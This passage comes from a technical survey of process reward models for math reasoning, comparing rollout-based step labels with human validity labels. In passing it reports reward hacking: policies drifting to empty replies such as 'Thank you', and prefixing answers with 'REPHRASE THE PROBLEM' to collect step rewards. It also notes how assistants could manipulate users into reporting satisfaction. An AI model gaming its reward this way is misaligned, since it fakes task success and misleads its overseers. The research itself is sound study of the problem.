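$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i,$$

which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest reward when the temperature $T$ is small. In their example, every step then becomes less likely, with the largest drop at the first incorrect step.

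*On Designing Effective RL Reward* keeps the sum of step rewards but limits the values it can take. One of its methods, Clip, sets the reward of most steps to 0 and gives only low-scoring steps a negative reward. Another, Delta, uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so the intermediate scores cancel in the sum, as in potential-based shaping.

None of these rules requires a model to answer the question. A response with a single true remark gets a perfect score under both the product and the minimum. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on the minimum alone eventually drifted towards empty replies or ones like "Thank you." To counter this, they added a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems.

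To combine the two kinds of reward, we have to decide how much weight to give validity. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, that any trace containing an invalid step loses $\lambda$, and that every wrong answer after the lemma comes from a later invalid step. The equilateral assumption then earns $0.90 - \lambda$ on average, and the lemma earns $0.70 - 0.30\lambda$. The lemma has the higher average reward when $\lambda$ exceeds $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$. The penalty does not grow with the length of the trace, so padding does not increase the reward, but the penalty is meant to change which policy is best.

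### Rewarding progress

Q-values have the same problem as validity labels when a policy receives them as rewards at every step. If a completer succeeds 90% of the time from the bare problem, it will also succeed about 90% of the time after a restatement, so each restatement gets a reward of about 0.9. Setlur and colleagues saw this happen when they added Q-values from another model to the outcome reward. Their policy learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and did not learn the better strategy of solving the problem.

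The advantage of a restatement is about zero, and this is a large part of Setlur and colleagues' case for rewarding progress. In a written solution, the next prefix is just the old one plus a step, so $A^\mu$ is the change in $V^\mu$ from one prefix to the next, and the value acts as a potential. For a trace with outcome $R$, the advantages add up to

$$\sum_t A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = R - V^\mu(s_0).$$

Finished traces do not all have potential 0 here, but the leftover term is $R$ itself, so adding this sum to the outcome reward only gives correct answers more weight. *AutoPSV* (2024) also labels steps by change, using the relative change in the score from a model trained on outcomes.

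Setlur and colleagues train the policy on the outcome reward plus the advantage under a separate completer, which they call the *prover*. The score for each step is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight. Using the policy as its own prover would add nothing. A policy gradient method multiplies each step's score by $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$, the direction that makes the step more likely, and averages over the steps that the policy writes. Since the probabilities of the possible next steps always sum to 1,

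$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,V^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0.$$

Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ from the score therefore leaves the average update unchanged, so $A^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$ give the same average update. With $\mu = \pi$, the combined score gives $1+\alpha$ times the update from outcomes alone, which is equivalent to a higher learning rate.

### Provers that can tell steps apart

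A different prover helps only if its success rate varies between the steps the policy might write, so a prover that always fails is as uninformative as one that can recover from any step.

Setlur and colleagues study provers that sample $K$ completions and count as successful if any of them is correct. Their success probability is

$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = 1 - \big(1 - Q^\pi(s,a)\big)^K.$$

This formula also gives the probability that a hard label from $K$ rollouts is 1. The average hard label over repeated samples therefore measures the value of this stronger prover rather than that of the original completer.

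In the triangle example, the lemma's success rate is 0.55 higher than the coordinate expansion's. With $K = 64$, the prover succeeds almost every time after either step, and the difference falls below 0.0001. If the problem were much harder and all four success rates were 50 times lower, the initial difference would be only 0.011, but a prover with $K = 50$ would increase it to about 0.37. Policies that rarely succeed thus gain more from a strong prover than capable ones do.

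Setlur and colleagues make this precise with a lower bound on how much one small, idealised update improves the policy. Up to constant factors, the average improvement in value is at least the learning rate times

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big].$$

The variance term is large when the prover's chance of success depends strongly on which step the policy takes. The other term is negative when the prover tends to do better after steps that hurt the policy's own chances. The prover need not be better than the policy, and a weaker model can help if its failures help distinguish good steps from bad ones. The bound assumes exact values and a policy that can adjust the probability of every step at every prefix separately.

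They illustrate the result with a toy task in which a policy must produce a hidden sequence of tokens, and a single number, called strength here, sets how capable each model is. A prover of strength 10 brought a policy that started at strength 5 to perfect accuracy in 350 iterations, while outcome reward alone was ineffective. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. The method also made their language models more accurate and reduced the amount of training they needed.

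However, even a well-chosen prover doesn't make the label reward validity. The formula for $K$ completions always increases with $Q^\pi$, so it ranks next steps from the same prefix in the same order as $Q^\pi$ does. The equilateral assumption therefore scores higher than the lemma for every $K$. A different model might reverse the order, but only because its own success rates happened to differ.

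### What the theorems on advantages and Q-values prove

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that advantages preserve the best policy in general, even when the next state is partly random. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of policy $\pi$. If each step earns its advantage under any fixed policy $\mu$, good or bad, then the expected total for $\pi$ is

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so any policy that maximises the left side also maximises $J(\pi)$. The paper extends this to learned approximations of $A^\mu$. If a reward model is close to $A^\mu$ on data covering the steps that policies might take, a policy that is nearly optimal for the reward model is also nearly optimal for the true reward.

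For Q-values they construct a counterexample with two decisions. The first leads to state $b$ or state $c$. The better option at $b$ gives a reward of 1 and the worse one 0, while the options at $c$ give 2/3 and 1/2. The policy $\mu$ behind the Q-values goes to $b$ but would choose the worse option in either state. The table compares the two routes when the learner, unlike $\mu$, makes the better second choice:

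| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $b$ | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through $c$ | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Adding Q-values makes $c$ look better, and the learner loses a third of the achievable reward as a result. The Q-value of going to $c$ includes what $\mu$ would earn there, and the next Q-value counts the reward at $c$ again. Advantages avoid this double counting. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie call the use of Q-values as rewards "theoretically incorrect", which is fair for sums over several steps but does not apply to choosing a single next step from one prefix, where Q-values and advantages rank the candidate steps in the same order.

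The theorem covers any fixed policy $\mu$, which is compatible with the finding that very strong and very weak provers are useless. If $\mu$ always succeeds from every unfinished prefix, its advantages are zero until the last step, where the advantage is $R - 1$. If it never succeeds, the last step's advantage is $R$ instead. In both cases the reward depends only on the outcome, so it preserves the best policy, as the theorem requires, but gives the learner no extra help in finding it.

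The theorem also doesn't fully cover Setlur and colleagues' update, which credits a step with its own advantage under the prover but not with the advantages of later steps. In the two-decision example, if the policy already chooses well at the second decision, the combined score is 1 for going to $b$ and $2/3 + \alpha/2$ for going to $c$. A weight $\alpha$ above 2/3 therefore favours $c$, the wrong route, and this kind of misalignment lowers their bound.

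In their main theorem, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that a learner given only the total reward of each trace needs more data than one given the true step rewards by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. This holds as long as the data cover the states and actions that matter. The learner can fit step rewards to the totals and then use an ordinary algorithm for step rewards.

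That condition is hard to meet for language models. If the state is the entire prefix, covering the states means covering the traces, as they acknowledge when they discuss models that write one token at a time. Emadi argues that as reasoning gets longer, the required coverage can grow exponentially, and the information a final outcome carries about an early step can shrink exponentially.

In Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem, the outcome is defined as the sum of the step rewards, so it makes sense to infer the parts from the total. Validity labels are not step rewards in this sense, because they do not add up to a final-answer score. If the outcome is "the model answered 1/3", then perfect coverage and endless data would show how well the equilateral assumption works, but not that it was unjustified.

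### When the labels agree

Two conditions make rollouts recover validity exactly. Treat a prefix as valid if all its steps are, and suppose that:

1. the completer never reaches the correct answer from an invalid prefix;
2. it has some chance of reaching the correct answer from every valid prefix.

Then a prefix is valid if and only if its success rate is above zero. A hard label can be wrong only when all $K$ rollouts from a valid prefix fail, which happens with probability $(1-q)^K$ for a prefix with success rate $q$. Keeping this probability below 1% takes 29 rollouts for the coordinate expansion, which has a success rate of 15%, and 228 for a valid step with a success rate of 2%.

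Emadi's model meets the first condition by defining success as the product of the step validities, so one invalid step means failure. The probability of success is then the chance that all remaining steps will be valid. A policy that maximises this probability will always choose a valid step when one can lead to success.

The agreement doesn't extend to advantages. If the two invalid openings in the triangle example never succeeded, the value before the opening would be 0.215. The lemma would then have an advantage of +0.485. The coordinate expansion would have an advantage of −0.065, even though it is valid and can lead to the answer. For the sign of the advantage to match validity, every valid step must also have a higher success rate than the policy's average. This holds, for example, if all valid next steps have the same positive success rate and some of the policy's steps are invalid.

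Under these conditions, a policy that maximises validity does not necessarily maximise success either. It can still write the coordinate expansion on every attempt and fail 85% of the time.

A language model graded only on its final answer does not strictly meet the first condition, because it has at least a tiny chance of writing the right answer after any step. In practice, a cutoff can still separate valid steps from invalid ones if the lowest success rate after a valid step is higher than the highest after an invalid one. Enough rollouts will then show which side of the cutoff a step is on. No such cutoff exists in the triangle example, because the equilateral assumption leads to the right answer more often than either valid step.

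### Do outcome rewards favour sound reasoning?

A weaker condition might be enough for training, since a reward could favour valid reasoning on average without identifying every invalid step. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* for models trained only on whether the final answer is correct. They call a whole chain of reasoning correct if it is logically accurate and complete, and they assume that correct chains reach the right answer more often than incorrect ones. They consider this plausible because pretraining on large amounts of text gives a model a strong tendency to reason logically.

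Their theorem concerns GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a training method that samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. Let $p$ be the share of sound chains, and let $q_s$ and $q_u$ be the success rates of sound and unsound chains. In a large group, the average reward is $p\,q_s + (1-p)\,q_u$. Subtracting it from each success rate and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the average scores

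$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(q_s-q_u)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p\,(q_s-q_u)}{\sigma}.$$

If $q_s > q_u$, sound chains score above zero and unsound ones score below. Wen and colleagues conclude that training then steadily increases the share of sound chains.

In the triangle example, assume that after a valid opening every correct answer comes from a sound chain and every wrong one from a later mistake. Their condition then holds comfortably:

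| Chains | Share | Success rate | Average GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 21.5% | 100% | +1.23 |
| Unsound | 78.5% | 23.2% | −0.34 |
| Unsound, with the equilateral opening | 20% | 90% | +1.03 |

Unsound chains score poorly on average, but those that assume the triangle is equilateral score almost as well as sound ones. Training therefore reinforces both and makes the chains that fail less likely.

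How far this goes depends on what training can change. Suppose first that it can adjust the probability of each whole chain separately. With a very weak KL penalty, only correct chains remain, in their original proportions. The share of sound chains rises, as Wen and colleagues predict, from 21.5% to 54.2%, but the share with the equilateral opening also rises, from 20% to 45.3%. The success rate of unsound chains climbs from 23.2% to 100%, because training removes those that fail and keeps those that work. Wen and colleagues expect this rate to fall during training, which would widen the gap between sound and unsound chains. Once every chain succeeds, the reward no longer distinguishes sound from unsound, so the sound share stops rising.

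The result is worse if training can change only the choice of opening and not the model's skill at finishing. With $Q$ as the reward in the earlier formula, the share of sound chains rises slightly to 23.9% at $\beta = 0.5$, falls to 18.6% at $\beta = 0.2$, and approaches zero as the model comes to open almost always with the equilateral assumption. Sound chains have a higher average score than unsound ones throughout, but their share falls because each opening's probability affects all the chains that begin with it, including the many that start with the lemma and fail. Wen and colleagues do not allow for this when they infer a growing share from a positive average score.

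Actual training changes openings and later steps together because they share parameters, so it probably falls between these cases. Wen and colleagues say that a base model with poor reasoning habits often needs fine-tuning before outcome rewards work well. The triangle example supports that advice. For the model with better algebra, valid openings succeed 87.9% of the time on average and invalid ones 60.7%, and the opening with the highest success rate is the valid coordinate expansion. Outcome reward alone would then be enough to steer the model away from the equilateral assumption.

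## Human and rollout labels compared on the same steps

Several groups have had people and completers label the same steps, and they report agreement between the two sets of labels of about 60% to 95%. The groups used different problems, completers and measures, so a higher figure doesn't always mean better labels.

### Grade-school and competition problems

*Math-Shepherd* compares rollout labels with human labels on 160 steps sampled from the GSM8K training set. Hard labels from LLaMA2-70B, with four rollouts per step, matched the human labels 86% of the time. With so few steps, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points. A completer with 13 billion parameters matched 85% of the time, a difference of one or two steps. Two older automatic methods did worse. Matching a step's numbers to those in a reference solution agreed with the human labels 75% of the time, and asking a model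 whether the reference solution entailed the step agreed between 61% and 76% of the time.

The completer had probably seen the questions it was labelling, because its training data was an expanded version of GSM8K. When the researchers trained a completer on GSM8K without those questions, its labels matched the human ones much less closely. They concluded that completers should see the questions in advance. That is sensible for labelling a training set, but it also means the 86% may not hold for new problems.

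Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew, while hard labels did not. The researchers measured this with cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With few rollouts, a soft label is often exactly 0 or 1, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer of these extreme values.

Xie and colleagues found much lower agreement on competition problems. They compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels on a subset of the PRM800K test set. All seven are Qwen2.5 models, and four specialise in mathematics. The last two columns show the scores after a correction described below.

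| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Corrected accuracy | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math 1.5B, base | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.669 | 0.731 |
| Math 1.5B, instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.691 | 0.717 |
| Math 7B, base | 0.646 | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Math 7B, instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.729 |
| General 7B, instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 | 0.682 | 0.685 |
| General 14B, instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.678 | 0.687 |
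| General 32B, instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 | 0.667 | 0.680 |

Larger completers did not reliably give better labels. Labels from the 32-billion-parameter general model matched human labels less often than those from the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Xie and colleagues used eight rollouts per step for their training data and report that rollout labels deviate substantially from human ones however many rollouts are sampled.

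### Discounting rollouts that correct the step

Their correction is the filter mentioned earlier, for rollouts in which a later step explicitly revises the one being labelled. A language model looks for such revisions, and a rollout that contains one counts as a failure for that step. Write $r_{k,t}=1$ when the judge finds such a revision of step $t$ in rollout $k$. The hard label becomes

$$y_t = \max_k\; \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*)\,(1 - r_{k,t}).$$

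The rule can change a label from 1 to 0 but not from 0 to 1, so it can't correct the 0 given to a valid step when the completer never reaches the right answer from it. A step also still gets a 1 if just one rollout succeeds without an explicit revision.

With a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 7.2 percentage points and F1 by 3.3 to 16.4. The three general models gained the most. The gap between the best and worst completer shrank from 5.5 points to 2.6, which suggests that explicit self-correction caused much of the difference between completers. But most of the disagreement with the human labels remained. The best combination, which used a 14-billion-parameter judge, reached an accuracy of only 0.710.

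### What a constant label would score

An accuracy of 0.61 would be poor if 90% of the steps belonged to one class, because a rule that gave every step the same label would score 0.90. The two reported scores are enough to work out roughly what such a rule would get here, assuming that F1 has its usual meaning for a single class. F1 is then twice the hits divided by twice the hits plus all the errors, where a hit is a member of the class that the labels identify. With accuracy $a$ and F1 score $F$, the hits as a share of all steps are

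$$h = \frac{F\,(1-a)}{2\,(1-F)}.$$

The class consists of the hits and the misses. Misses are errors, so they make up at most $1-a$ of the steps, and the class makes up between $h$ and $h + (1-a)$. Its share is below 59.4% based on the 32B model's uncorrected scores, and above 45.0% based on the smallest base model's corrected scores. All the other pairs of scores are consistent with that range.

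Giving every step the same label would therefore yield an accuracy of at most about 0.59. If that label were always the class that F1 measures, the F1 would be between 0.62 and 0.75. All seven completers have higher accuracy than this baseline, but for two of them the difference may be less than two points. The three general models have lower F1 than the baseline, and the other four may too.

The same arithmetic suggests that F1 measures how well the labels identify incorrect steps. The correction only changes labels from correct to incorrect, so it cannot increase the number of correct steps that are labeled correct. But for the general 7B model, hits rise from 21% to 35% of all steps. Hits must therefore be incorrect steps that are labeled incorrect, unless the two sets of labels came from different rollouts.

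If so, the completers make different kinds of mistakes, even though their accuracies differ by only 2.4 points. The 32B model's uncorrected labels mark 38% to 50% of the incorrect steps as wrong, and at most 26% of the correct ones. The smallest base model marks 67% to 89% of the incorrect steps as wrong, but also 37% to 53% of the correct ones.

### Errors placed too early and too late

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured these two kinds of mistake separately. They ran four completers on the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, with eight rollouts per step, and took the first step with no successful rollout as the first error. They compared its location with the one human annotators had marked, treating a solution without errors as having its first error at infinity.

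If rollout labels place the first error too early, the completer failed every time from a valid prefix. If they place it too late, the completer reached the right answer at least once after the real error. Ding and colleagues suggest that the completer can repair the first error but fails as more errors accumulate, so the label turns to 0 a few steps later.

To see how these mistakes depend on the completer's ability, they also sampled 16 solutions from scratch for each problem. They call the share that succeed the completer's *self-confidence*, although it is just the success probability of the bare problem. Error locations that were too early came mostly from problems the completer rarely solved. For the more capable Qwen2.5-Math-7B, locations that were too late came mostly from problems it usually solved, while for Llama-3.1-8B they were spread more evenly. When a completer misplaced an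 error in a problem it usually solved, it typically placed it shortly after the real location.

Before any correction, 56.2% of the labels from Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% of those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were wrong. These rates are per solution and aren't directly comparable with *Math-Shepherd*'s 14%, which is per step, because one wrong step label can make the error location wrong for a whole solution. If each step label were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the location would be right only $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ of the time for solutions that needed seven correct labels, so a 10% error rate per step would become 52% per solution.

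Ding and colleagues' full procedure reduced the figures to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. Much of the reduction probably comes from keeping only problems that the completer usually solves, which removes most of the locations that are too early. This helps less with locations that are too late, which may be why Qwen, the stronger completer, ended up with more wrong labels than Llama.

### Dividing by the success rate on the whole problem

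Their procedure also adjusts the labels for the completer's ability. If $c_t$ is the fraction of rollouts that succeed after step $t$ and $c_0$ is the completer's success rate on the bare problem, the adjusted label is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{c_t}{c_0},\,1\right).$$

They apply it starting two steps before the first step with no successful rollout, because the real error is probably near that step. Earlier steps keep their hard labels.

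In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same ratio, which they call the step's contribution, and label a step correct if the ratio exceeds 0.5. They average over two completers and keep sampling until each has solved the bare problem at least ten times. They also replace the number of successes with a sum weighted by log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability per token. As published, the formula gives more weight to rollouts that are less likely under the completer. It is unclear why that should be more accurate, since sampling produces rollouts in proportion to their probability, which makes the unweighted fraction of successes an unbiased estimate of the success rate.

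To choose the threshold, Sun and colleagues compared the ratio with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K. Some steps that people had marked incorrect had successful rollouts, and the proportion of correct steps rose with the ratio. They concluded that any threshold between 0 and 1 would separate correct from incorrect steps better than the usual rule of accepting a step after one success.

The ratio helps because it adjusts for the difficulty of the problem. In the earlier example, an invalid step has a 10% success rate and a valid one has 2%, so neither hard nor soft labels can put them in the right order. If the completer normally solves the first problem 80% of the time and the second 2%, the ratios are 0.125 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 labels both steps correctly.

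Within one problem, however, every step has the same denominator, so the ratio leaves the order unchanged. It also doesn't make different completers agree, as the triangle example shows. The first model solves that problem 39.7% of the time and the second, which is better at algebra, 79.7%:

| Opening step | First model, success rate | First model, adjusted | Second model, success rate | Second model, adjusted |
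|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral assumption | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Lemma | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| General coordinates | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Sign error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Dividing by the success rate narrows the gap between the two models' labels for the coordinate expansion from 0.80 to 0.62, but it creates a gap for the lemma, where the labels had matched. The division would make the labels independent of which model completes the solution only if a stronger model did better by the same factor after every step. Both models give the invalid equilateral assumption the highest possible label.

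Ding and colleagues describe the adjusted label as an approximation of the label an ideal completer would give. That ideal label might not be a good measure of validity, though, because a completer that could recover from every error would label every step correct.

### Steps on which a weak and a strong completer agree

A weak completer tends to fail even after valid steps, and a strong one tends to reach the correct answer even after invalid steps, so a label they agree on is more likely to be right. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Athena* on the steps from 50 PRM800K problems, using hard labels from eight rollouts. Mistral-7B's labels matched the human labels 78.2% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's matched 83.4% of the time. When the two models gave a step the same label, it matched the human label 94.1% of the time.

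The higher figure covers fewer steps. There are only two labels, so exactly one completer is right whenever they disagree. That fixes the share $k$ of steps on which they agree:

$$0.782 + 0.834 = 2(0.941\,k) + (1-k), \qquad k \approx 0.70.$$

The filter thus discards about 30% of the steps. On a further 4% both completers are wrong, and those labels survive.

Pairing completers of similar strength helped much less than pairing a weak one with a strong one. On the steps where they agreed, two weak completers reached 82.3% and two strong ones 85.6%, while the four weak-strong pairs reached 93.8% to 95.2%. By the same calculation, the two weak completers agreed on about 90% of the steps and the two strong ones on about 96%, so each pair made mostly the same mistakes. A weak and a strong completer were wrong on the same steps about as often as expected by chance. This supports Ding and colleagues'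 account that completers of different strength fail for different reasons. Adding more completers brought no significant improvement.

The base rate matters here too. *Athena* reports that 76% of PRM800K's labels are positive, 12% neutral and 12% negative. If the 50 problems had the same mix and neutral counted as correct, calling every step correct would score 88%, better than any single completer tested. The filtered labels would still beat that score by six points, compared with their sixteen-point lead over the weak completer. Agreement may also be more common on correct steps, which would make the base rate among the surviving steps even higher.

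Whether the filter removes an invalid step that leads to the right answer depends on why the step works. If only the strong completer can recover from the step, the two completers will usually disagree and the filter will remove it. The equilateral assumption makes the problem easier for both completers, so both would label the step correct and the filter would keep it. The filter might remove the coordinate expansion, since the first model has about a 27% chance of failing all eight rollouts.

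The method also needs a strong completer that still fails sometimes. When the researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length and reconsider its work, it labelled more than 98% of the steps correct. Hard labels from such a model are nearly constant, so the filter would keep almost exactly the steps that the weak completer labels correct.

### Outcome-trained models that agree with step labels

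In an older, contrasting result, Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model (ORM) on GSM8K to predict after every step whether the final answer would be correct. On 913 steps from 162 solutions, its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time but matched outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77%.

We should expect part of this from any good forecast. For example, suppose a six-step solution goes wrong at step 4 and ends with a wrong answer. The human labels mark the first three steps correct and the last three incorrect, while the outcome label marks all six incorrect. A model that predicts success for the first three steps and failure from step 4 onward matches every human label but only half of the outcome labels. Its predictions are reasonable given the steps written so far, but it has not necessarily learned anything about validity.

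That explanation doesn't work for the last step, where the answer is already written. The two labels can differ there only if the answer is right and the reasoning contains a mistake. The ORM agreed more with the step labels in these cases, so it must have predicted failure for more than half of them. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising sound steps was easier for the ORM than working out the answer and checking it. Only a few of the 162 solutions can have fit this description, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

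They warned against generalising from the result. It may depend on how hard the answer is to compute without the reasoning, and on how rarely wrong steps in mathematics lead to the right answer. In other domains they expect undesirable behaviour to help more often, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. Within mathematics, the result predates completers that routinely correct themselves. It also concerns a trained model's predictions, which can average out noise in individual labels, whereas Xie and colleagues assessed the labels themselves.

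### Noisy labels or another quantity

Where human and rollout labels disagree, the rollout labels may be poor estimates of validity or good estimates of success. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the first view of a dataset with 3.17 million steps from problems with images. With 16 rollouts per step, the hard rule marks only 3.57% of the steps as errors. They think steps with very few successful rollouts are probably mislabeled, because the completer succeeded by accident or corrected itself. In their mathematical analysis, they assume that each step's true label flips with a fixed probability, though they acknowledge that the real rate varies between steps.

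On the second reading, one success in 16 indicates a low chance of success but is weak evidence about the step's validity, since a valid step in a hard problem could easily produce the same result.

It helps to split the difference between a soft label and a human label into parts. Let $\hat q$ be the fraction of rollouts that succeed, $q^\mu$ the true success probability for completer $\mu$, $c$ the step's validity and $h$ the human label. Then

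$$\hat q - h = \underbrace{(\hat q - q^\mu)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(q^\mu - c)}_{\text{success versus validity}} + \underbrace{(c - h)}_{\text{human error}}.$$

More rollouts shrink only the first term. The second term depends on the completer. For the coordinate expansion, it is −0.85 with the first model and −0.05 with the second model, so a better completer nearly removes it. For the equilateral assumption, it is +0.90 with both models, and even averaging over many completers might leave it large.

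Better annotation would address the third term, but that term is probably too small to explain the results on competition problems. Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed 87% of the time on solutions with correct answers, which implies an error rate of about 7% each if two annotators err independently and equally often. Xie and colleagues' labels differed from the human labels on 29% to 39% of steps, though some of that gap may also come from PRM800K's instructions, which cover more than correctness.

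The pattern of disagreement fits the second reading better. Random flips would not place the first error mostly too early on hard problems and too late on easy ones, or produce the same mistakes in two models of similar strength. Ding and colleagues write that a PRM trained on these labels estimates the completer's potential, which "differs significantly from the correctness of the current step", although they then call the difference noise.

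The first reading is still useful to someone who needs validity labels and can't afford annotators. They can bring rollout labels closer to human judgement by discounting explicit corrections, or by keeping only the steps on which a weak and a strong completer agree. But these changes can make the labels worse estimates of success. Xie and colleagues' rule, for example, counts it as a failure when a completer makes an error and then fixes it, even though the completer reaches the right answer.

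None of these comparisons shows whether the original labels estimate success well, because a human label of "incorrect" is not evidence that an estimated success rate of 90% is wrong. Testing the estimates would require fresh rollouts from the same completer or from the policy that will use the scores.

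## What reward models learn from each label

A reward model learns from many labels, so random errors in the labels may average out during training. A systematic difference between validity and success probability shouldn't average out, and we can look for it by training the same model separately on each kind of label. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, made the most detailed comparison of this kind.

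### Four sets of labels, two tests

Each of their PRMs started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which already writes mathematical solutions. They replaced its word-predicting output layer with a small scoring head and trained each model on one of four datasets. Two datasets had hard rollout labels, the public *Math-Shepherd* data and 860,000 samples of their own with eight rollouts per step. For the third, they kept their own solutions but had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge each step. The fourth was PRM800K, which has human labels.

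In the first test, best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to every problem in seven benchmarks. The PRM picked the solution with the highest product of step scores, which was graded only on its final answer. In the second test, ProcessBench, the PRM has to locate the first error in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

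| Training labels | Samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, the team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, the team's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on the team's rollout labels chose correct answers slightly more often than the PRM trained on human labels, but it was much worse at finding errors.

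The evidence for the best-of-8 difference is weak. The difference is one point, compared with 16.4 on ProcessBench, and most of it comes from Minerva Math, where the rollout-trained PRM led 41.9 to 37.1. Minerva Math has 272 problems, so that gap is 13 answers. On the other six benchmarks, the rollout-trained PRM led by less than 0.4 points on average. All four PRMs also scored below majority voting, which takes the most common of the eight answers and scored 66.2.

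The human labels also covered different solutions, written by a version of GPT-4, so the comparison mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of the data. The judge and the rollouts labelled the same solutions, which makes that comparison cleaner. It shows a smaller reversal, with the rollout-trained PRM 0.6 points ahead on best-of-8 and 6.4 behind on ProcessBench. The judge scored only 61.2 on ProcessBench, while o1-mini, a stronger model of the time, scored 87.9. Labels from a better judge might widen the gap in error finding.

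### Correct solutions to hard problems

The ProcessBench results for the same two PRMs look very different on easy and hard problems:

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-trained: first errors found | 62.3% | 35.2% | 12.7% | 12.1% |
| Rollout-trained: correct solutions accepted | 91.2% | 71.9% | 41.3% | 54.4% |
| Judge-trained: first errors found | 44.0% | 33.5% | 24.7% | 22.3% |
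| Judge-trained: correct solutions accepted | 99.0% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 95.4% |

On grade-school problems, the rollout-trained PRM found more errors than the judge-trained one, but on OlympiadBench it reported an error in more than half of the solutions that had none.

We would expect this from a model that predicts success. The early steps of a hard problem have a low success probability even when they are valid, so the PRM marks one of them as the error. For the same reason, it marks a step before the real mistake in a flawed solution, which ProcessBench counts as a miss. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that rollout labels on hard problems tend to place the first error too early.

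The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data had the opposite problem. It accepted 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions but found only 7.4% of the errors. This may be because the completer that produced those labels had probably seen the questions in training, so it would have failed less often after valid steps.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how best-of-N is scored. A solution with a flawed step and the right answer gets full credit, so a PRM that gives it a low score because of the flaw may do worse on best-of-N.

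It loses the point only if it then chooses a wrong answer, though. Suppose that at least one candidate is entirely valid on a share $a$ of the problems, and that on a further share $b$ some candidates have the right answer but all are flawed. A perfect judge of final answers would score $a + b$. A perfect PRM for validity would choose a valid solution whenever there was one and would otherwise have to guess among flawed candidates. If a fraction $f$ of those candidates have the right answer, it scores

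$$a + f\,b,$$

which is lower by $(1-f)\,b$. In the triangle example, rejecting a solution that assumes an equilateral triangle costs nothing if another candidate reaches 1/3 through the lemma.

To find out how often solutions with correct answers contain flawed reasoning, the Qwen team sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. They then randomly selected solutions with correct answers and checked the reasoning by hand. A substantial share contained errors, and more did on harder problems. This audit counts individual solutions, so it doesn't measure $b$, which depends on whether the other candidates for the same problem were flawed too.

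ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data located the error in about 4% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K in about 33%. The team reports 3.8% and 38.2% because it weights the four subsets equally, even though the GSM8K subset has only seven such solutions. Every publicly available PRM the team tested, apart from those it released, averaged below 50%.

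They conclude that best-of-N inflates the apparent quality of PRMs that tolerate solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning. That is fair if the PRM is supposed to check reasoning, but a PRM that forecasts final answers should give these solutions a high score.

### From step scores to a solution score

Best-of-N needs one number per solution, and the best way to compute it depends on what the step scores mean. Take two invented solutions with three steps each:

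| Step scores | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
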